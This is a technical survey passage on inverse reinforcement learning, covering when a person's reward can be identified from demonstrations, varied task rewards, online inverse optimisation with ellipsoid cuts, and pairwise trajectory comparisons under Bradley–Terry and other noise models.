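All these results require the learner to vary the environment while θ stays fixed. Varying the environment is often easy with machines and simulators. A robotics laboratory can change an object's weight or friction, and a driving simulator can change the road conditions, but every demonstration takes up a skilled operator's time. For settings outside the laboratory, Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one person as their surroundings change on their own, as constantly happens in economics and finance. The person must then adapt to each change.

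People may take a while to adapt, and until they do, the learner can mistake a habit for a preference. Suppose someone who likes being in C goes right from A 80 per cent of the time, and the learner swaps the effects of the two actions. Once the person notices, they will go left 80 per cent of the time, but until then they will keep going right and end up in B. A liking for the act of going right would perfectly explain their behaviour both before the swap and just after it, so the learner will conclude that they like going right and don't care about C. The learner could discard the records from just after the swap and wait for the person to adjust, but the longer it waits, the more time θ has to change.

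Economists often assume that θ stays fixed. For example, the predictions in the Danish car study that Rawat and Rust describe hold only if a new tax doesn't change what people want from a car. That seems reasonable for a tax, but it is less obviously true when someone moves from a city to the countryside, because they may come to enjoy driving. Comparing different people in different environments avoids having to wait for one person's environment to change, but it requires the stronger assumption that they all share a reward.

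If a person is soft-optimal, the learner can partly check the assumption that their reward is the same in both environments. With ten states and four actions, the 40 equations determine 19 quantities, leaving 21 equations that must hold if one reward explains both records. If they fail by more than sampling error allows, either the person's reward has changed or the model of their behaviour is wrong, but the learner can't tell which from the equations. The check also misses any change in θ that amounts to potential shaping in the second environment, because the person behaves there exactly as they would have without the change.

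The check is weaker for people who act strictly optimally, because a constant reward fits any behaviour. If someone chooses C over A in one environment and A over C in the next, the learner will conclude that they are indifferent, even though they may have changed their mind.

Some environments are also too dangerous to build. In Amin and Singh's procedure, every gamble includes the worst state. If that state is a car crash, the learner has to create a real chance of one. The learner could use a milder state as the bottom of the scale, but people would then always prefer the gamble to any state worse than that, and the learner would not find out how much worse those states were. A driving simulator makes the crash harmless, but drivers who know this may try less hard to avoid it.

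## What can be learned if only the task reward changes?

When an environment is too dangerous or expensive to rebuild, a learner may still be able to change people's rewards for acting in it. For example, an employer can add a bonus, or a city can charge for parking, without altering any transition probabilities. In these cases, the environment E stays fixed while the task reward R varies.

### A task reward that never changes

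Suppose first that the learner knows the task reward, but that it is the same in every demonstration. The person maximises θ + R, so the condition for π to be optimal becomes

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹(θ + R) ≥ 0 for every action a.

*Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008) uses Ng and Russell's condition in this form to study how people respond to incentives. The matrices are the same as before, so θ + R must lie in the cone that contained θ when R was zero. The values of θ that fit therefore form the same cone, moved so that its tip is at −R instead of 0.

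If R in the left-or-right example is −0.4 for each step in C and 0 elsewhere, a person with the true reward (0.32, 0, 0.8) still goes right, because each step in C is worth 0.4 in total and each step in B is worth nothing. The learner can conclude that θ(C) is at least θ(B) + 0.4. The rewards that satisfy this condition fill 32 per cent of the box of rewards from −1 to 1, compared with 50 per cent when R was zero. They still include the rival (1, 0, 0.5).

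The new cone excludes the zero reward function, but it is as wide as the old one and extends just as far. More demonstrations would not shrink it unless R varied.

### Putting a price on a preference

Now the learner can vary the penalty r for each step in C. The person's total reward is (0.32, 0, 0.8 − r), so they go right if r is below 0.8 and left if it is above. The learner can find this threshold, which equals θ(C) − θ(B), by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. If all rewards lie between −1 and 1, going right with no penalty shows that the difference is between 0 and 2. The person then goes left with a penalty of 1 and right with penalties of 0.5 and 0.75, so the difference is between 0.75 and 1. After seven halvings, the middle of the remaining interval is within 0.01 of the true difference.

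This rules out the rival (1, 0, 0.5), since a person with that reward would switch at 0.5. It also rules out (0.64, 0, 1.6), which is the true reward doubled and would put the switch at 1.6. With R = 0, no change of environment could have distinguished the true reward from its double, because every cone contains all positive multiples of its members. Cones with different tips don't have this property, so their intersection can fix the reward's scale.

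Amin and colleagues therefore use a stricter definition of equivalence than Amin and Singh did. Two state rewards are equivalent if they lead to the same optimal policies for every environment and every task reward, which happens only if they differ by a constant. Any other pair, θ and θ′, can be separated by setting the task reward to R = −θ′. A person with reward θ′ then has no preferences, while a person with reward θ still prefers some state to another.

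The scale of the reward matters to anyone who wants to change behaviour. Zhang and Parkes give the example of a car buyer who won't be swayed by a five-dollar discount. A seller who had learned the buyer's relative preferences but not their scale might offer the discount anyway.

The method assumes that people add the task reward to their own reward at face value. If someone counts each unit of R as k units, the learner will infer θ/k. This error is harmless as long as k is constant, because maximising θ + kR and maximising θ/k + R lead to the same choices. It is harmful if k depends on the size of the offer or on the kind of task.

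People may also respond strategically. A person who notices that refusing an offer brings a better one has a reason to refuse offers they would otherwise accept, and the learner will then overestimate how strong their preference is. Zhang and Parkes rule this out by assuming that people don't consider future incentives. They report that a simple rule can still teach a strategic person the desired behaviour if the person is patient enough, but teaching a behaviour is a different aim from learning a reward.

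In their procedure, the learner guesses a reward, offers the incentive that would produce the desired policy if the guess were right, and observes how the person responds. If the person does something else, the response adds a new shifted cone and the learner guesses again. The procedure stops as soon as the person follows the desired policy, whether or not the guess was correct. In simulations for a companion paper, *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* (2008), the procedure took very few rounds with up to 20 states and five actions. *Policy teaching through reward function learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) gives conditions under which the number of rounds grows only logarithmically.

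### What no payment can reveal

The learner can't learn anything about θ(A) from the penalty on C. A penalty or bonus for being in A wouldn't help either, because every policy spends the same amount of time there, and none after the first step. The reward (1, 0, 0.8) therefore fits the person's behaviour under every possible task reward, although it makes A the best state.

The same problem is less obvious in the parking example. A courteous driver whose reward is −0.5 in the tight bay and 0 elsewhere will switch to that bay for a subsidy of 0.5 per step. A driver who hates being parked and gets −5 in either bay will switch for the same subsidy, because the lane is worth −4.5 to that driver and the tight bay −5. These two drivers behave identically under any task reward. With only two policies, the learner can measure only the difference in value between them.

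With more policies, the learner can measure such a difference for every pair, in units of the task reward. These differences are enough to predict the person's behaviour in any new task in the same environment. But if adding some vector v to the reward changes the value of every policy by the same amount, the learner cannot determine from any task reward how much of v the person's reward contains. A constant vector always has this property, because the occupancies of any policy sum to 1.

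If the learner knows the noise level λ, soft-optimal people reveal these differences without any payments. The learner can calculate θ + R up to potential shaping from their choice frequencies. Subtracting R then gives θ up to potential shaping, just as a demonstration with R = 0 would. Varying the task reward can reveal nothing more except λ. Suppose someone goes right from A 80 per cent of the time, and the learner offers a single payment of 1 for going left. If the share going right falls to 60 per cent, λ is 1, and if it falls only to 71 per cent, λ is 2.

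### How much do the policies differ?

Amin and colleagues measure how informative a fixed environment can be. They set the reward of one reference state to 0, which removes the unknown constant and leaves d states to learn about. The occupancy vectors of the K policies, without the reference state, form the columns of a matrix X. They subtract the average column from each column and define spread(X) as the dth largest singular value of the result. Spread(X) measures how much the policies differ in the direction where they differ least.

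If the spread is zero, some part of the reward will stay hidden forever. If it is positive, a suitable sequence of task rewards reduces the largest error in any state's reward to at most

ε√((K − 1)/2) / spread(X),

where ε is the loss that the person tolerates before correcting the learner. The number of tasks needed is of order d² log(d/ε). The table applies this bound to three versions of the left-or-right environment, with B as the reference state and γ = 0.9.

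| Choices in A | Largest possible share of time in A | Spread | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 0 | 0 | None |
| Left, right or stay | 100% | 0.58 | 1.7ε |
| Left, right or try to stay, which works one time in ten and otherwise leads to B | 1.1% | 0.008 | 129ε |

In the third version, the learner can in principle find θ(A), but an error in its estimate changes a policy's value by only about a hundredth of that error. With ε = 0.01, the bound exceeds 1, so it doesn't help a learner who already knows that θ(A) lies between −1 and 1.

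To reach the bound, the learner keeps a current guess c and sets the task reward to −c. If the guess is right, the total reward is zero everywhere and no proposal can be a mistake. If the guess is too far off, one policy must be more than ε better than another, so the learner can make a mistake and learn from the correction. The theorem shows that some sequence of proposals reaches the bound but gives no way to find one, because all policies look equally good to the learner and it can't tell which would provoke a correction.

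K can also be very large, since an environment with ten states and four actions has over a million deterministic policies. Amin and colleagues point out that the bound holds for any subset of these policies, so the learner can use a few that differ widely. For example, if a person can move to any of ten states in one step and stay there, the ten policies that each go to a different state and stay there give a bound of 6.7ε.

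A learner who can choose one environment freely before varying the task reward can do much better. Amin and colleagues make the reference state absorbing. The person may start in any other state, and in each of these can either stay or move to the reference state. Staying in s shows that θ(s) + R(s) is at least 0, and leaving shows that it is at most 0. The learner can then halve the interval for every state at the same time.

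Let B be the reference state again. With R = −0.5 in A and C, the person leaves A and stays in C. With R = −0.25 in A and R = −0.75 in C, they stay in both. The learner now knows that θ(A) is between 0.25 and 0.5 and that θ(C) is at least 0.75.

The number of demonstrations needed is of order log(1/ε), regardless of the number of states. If every reward is within 1 of the reference state's, seven demonstrations are enough to determine them all to within 0.01. The gamble procedure needed more environments when there were more states. It also relied on people weighing probabilities correctly, which is unnecessary here because every action's outcome is certain. Both procedures need many more demonstrations if each shows only a single trajectory.

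### When the learner can't choose the tasks

Most people don't choose their tasks to inform a learner, so Amin and colleagues also consider tasks that arrive in an arbitrary order, with different environments and task rewards. As before, the learner proposes a policy for each task, and the person demonstrates a better one only if the proposal is more than ε worse than optimal. Their algorithm maintains an ellipsoid, a stretched ball in d dimensions, that always contains the true reward.

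1. Start with the smallest ellipsoid around the box of rewards from −1 to 1.
2. For each task, take the centre c of the ellipsoid as the current guess and propose the best policy for c + R.
3. If the person accepts the proposal, leave the ellipsoid unchanged.
4. If the person demonstrates a better policy, cut the ellipsoid in half through its centre, keep the half that agrees with the demonstration, and draw the smallest ellipsoid around that half.

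To see where to cut, let η be the occupancy vector of the proposal and η* that of the person's policy. The proposal was a mistake, so (θ + R) · (η* − η) > ε. It looked best to the learner, so (c + R) · (η* − η) ≤ 0. Subtracting the second inequality from the first cancels the task reward and leaves

(θ − c) · (η* − η) > ε.

The true reward is therefore on the side of the cut where this product is positive. Each cut multiplies the ellipsoid's volume by at most e^(−1/(2(d + 1))), which for d = 10 is a reduction of at least 4.4 per cent. The volume can't shrink forever, because a cut never removes a reward that is within ε/2 of the true one in every state. The ellipsoid starts as a ball of radius √d and always contains a ball of radius ε/4. Comparing the two volumes shows that

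number of mistakes ≤ 2d(d + 1) log(4√d/ε).

For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, this is about 1,065 mistakes, whether the learner faces 2,000 tasks or 2 billion.

Amin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee fewer than order d log(1/ε) mistakes. In their proof, an adversary asks about one state at a time and sets the task reward to give the learner about an even chance of being wrong. Each answer halves the interval for one state, while a demonstration in the specially built environment halves the intervals for all states. For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, the adversary can force only about five mistakes, far below 1,065.

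Much of that gap comes from the ellipsoid. A learner can instead keep the exact set of rewards that remain possible and guess its centre of gravity. *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms* (Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2021) builds on a theorem by Grünbaum, which implies that any cut through the centre of gravity of a convex set removes at least 37 per cent of its volume. With this rule, the argument above gives a limit of 80 mistakes instead of 1,065, though the centre of gravity is harder to compute.

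In practice the learner often sees only trajectories. For this case, Amin and colleagues let the person check each of the learner's actions. When an action is more than ε worse than the best one, the person demonstrates from that state, because a demonstration from the start might never reach it. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, each demonstration lasts 48 steps. A single trajectory is partly random, so the learner averages a batch of them before each cut. This raises the limit on mistakes to order d²/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors.

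### Few mistakes, unknown reward

A learner can stop making mistakes long before it knows θ. In the left-or-right environment with ε = 0.1 and B as the reference state, the learner's first guess is 0 for both A and C. R is zero in the first task, so both directions look equally good, and the learner happens to propose left. The person corrects it, and its guess for C rises to 0.47. The second task puts a penalty of 0.6 on C. The learner proposes left again, which loses 0.2, and the correction raises its guess for C to 0.79.

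From then on, no task reward in this environment can make the learner lose more than 0.1. But it still has its initial guess of 0 for A, and the true value is 0.32. If a later task lets the person stay in A and gives a reward of 0.6 per step for staying, then staying is worth 0.92 and going to C is worth 0.8. The learner will go to C, which will be its third mistake.

Amin and colleagues prove that a learner who could never make another mistake, whatever the task, must have a guess within ε of the true reward in every state. But a learner that doesn't choose its tasks can't check whether it has reached that point, because a long run without corrections may mean only that the tasks have been alike.

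Later research on this problem, called online inverse optimisation, mostly tries to limit the total loss instead of finding the reward. Gollapudi and colleagues describe a map service that suggests routes and observes which ones its users take. *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a junior doctor who recommends a treatment for each patient and then sees what a senior doctor chooses. The senior doctor weighs d attributes, such as effectiveness and side effects, but never explains the weights.

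Early bounds on the total loss grew with the number of patients. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gave an efficient method whose total loss is at most of order d, regardless of the number of patients. An AI system called Cogentic found the paper's main result from a single prompt. A month later, Gupta and colleagues reduced the bound to less than 13√d. With ten attributes (d = 10), the junior doctor loses at most about 40 in total, on a scale where the worst possible recommendation gives a loss of 2. *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (2026) obtains a bound of the same order from a more general result.

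No method can improve on order √d. An adversary can offer d choices that each depend on a different attribute, and the junior doctor can only guess what to recommend about an attribute until they have seen the senior doctor's view of it.

Gupta and colleagues' method never rules out any set of weights, so even the best possible guarantee on losses doesn't require narrowing down the reward. Cai and colleagues think the reward can't be identified. They also show that the senior doctor can make imperfect choices, as long as each is at least as good, by the senior doctor's own standards, as what the junior doctor recommended.

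### Asking people to compare trajectories

Demonstrations aren't the only data available in a fixed environment. The learner can also show someone two trajectories and ask which is better. The usual model of the answers, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is

P(first preferred to second) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[G₁ − G₂])),

where G₁ and G₂ are the discounted total rewards of the two trajectories and β measures how consistent the answers are. The closer the totals, the more often people give the wrong answer. If the learner knows β and asks about each pair many times, the frequency of each answer reveals G₁ − G₂ exactly.

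Skalse and colleagues prove that what such comparisons reveal about the reward depends on which trajectories the learner can show. If it can show fragments of any length from anywhere in the environment, the answers determine the reward for every possible transition. They also determine the constant, because an empty fragment has a total reward of 0, and comparing it with a single step gives the reward for that step. If the learner can show only complete trajectories from the starting states, potential shaping can still change the reward without changing the answers, as long as Φ is the same in all of those states.

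The two people both go right from A 80 per cent of the time, one because going right itself earns a reward of 1.39 and the other because each step in C earns a reward of 0.15. The table shows how often each would prefer the first option when β = 1.

| Comparison | Likes going right | Likes being in C |
|---|---|---|
| One step right from A, or one step in B | 80% | 50% |
| One step in C, or one step in B | 50% | 54% |
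| Always right from A, or always left | 80% | 80% |

The fragments in the first two rows distinguish the two people, but the complete trajectories in the last row don't. Comparing fragments can therefore remove an ambiguity that demonstrations and payments can't remove unless the environment changes. But it can't reveal the value of arriving in A, since no possible trajectory arrives there.

These results assume that people judge a fragment only by the rewards inside it. But someone who likes being in C might well prefer the step from A to C over the step from A to B because of where it leads. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) considers an alternative in which people judge a fragment by how far it falls short of the best they could have done. Going left leaves the second person 1.39 worse off in the long run, so under this model they would prefer the step to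 C 80 per cent of the time. A learner who assumed Bradley–Terry would conclude that the person likes the act of going right.

### How much depends on the noise

Error-free comparisons reveal only an order, which may not settle whether a gamble is worth taking, as the earlier choice between staying in A and tossing a coin showed. Demonstrations would help, because someone who takes the gamble shows that it is worth at least as much to them as the safe option. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that combining two data sources always reduces the ambiguity if each can separate some rewards that the other can't.

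Errors are informative only if the learner knows how they arise. In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) consider a link function, which converts a difference in reward into the probability of an answer. They prove that if the learner knows the link function and it is steep enough everywhere, learning a good policy from comparisons takes no more interaction with the environment than learning from rewards. If there are even two candidates for the link function, it can be impossible to determine the best policy.

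Suppose people prefer a middling outcome to a bad one 70 per cent of the time, a good outcome to the middling one 80 per cent of the time, and the good to the bad 90.3 per cent of the time. The Bradley–Terry model fits these figures exactly and places the middling outcome's reward 38 per cent of the way from bad to good. Another link function, which gives 70, 80 and 90.3 per cent for reward differences of 0.9, 1.1 and 2, fits them equally well but places it at 45 per cent. If a machine must choose between the middling outcome for certain and a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of the good outcome and a 60 per cent chance of the bad one, it should gamble under the Bradley–Terry model but take the middling outcome under the other.

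*Sign-SZPO* (2025) concludes that recovering the true reward is difficult, if not impossible, when the link function is unknown. Its method uses the comparisons only to estimate which of two policies is better, and improves the policy without calculating a reward.

As with soft-optimal choices, a learner that doesn't know how noisy the answers are can't recover the scale of the reward, even with the right link function. From comparisons alone, it can therefore measure rewards only in units of the noise, whereas payments let it measure them in units of the task reward. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) fixes the scale by requiring the reward weights to sum to 1.

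The identifiability problem is worse if people judge some options less consistently than others. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that the learner can recover both the reward and the noise for each option if people also say whether the option meets each of two fixed standards, one higher than the other.

The learner can test part of the Bradley–Terry model. If one reward function explains all the answers, the log odds must add up to zero around any cycle of comparisons, as they do for the figures of 70, 80 and 90.3 per cent. If people instead preferred the good outcome to the bad one 95 per cent of the time, no reward would fit. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) argues that when people pay more attention to some comparisons than to others, their answers will generally fail this test. Fitting the model anyway can reverse the ranking that the same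 people would give after careful thought. A habit of favouring short or familiar answers also passes the test, so passing it doesn't prove that the reward is sound.

Skalse and colleagues stress that their results rely heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. Real data are far from meeting either condition. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) reports that the Bradley–Terry model poorly predicted how strongly people said they preferred one answer to another. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of each pair, so the learner can't tell whether someone would choose the same option 51 or 99 per cent of the time.
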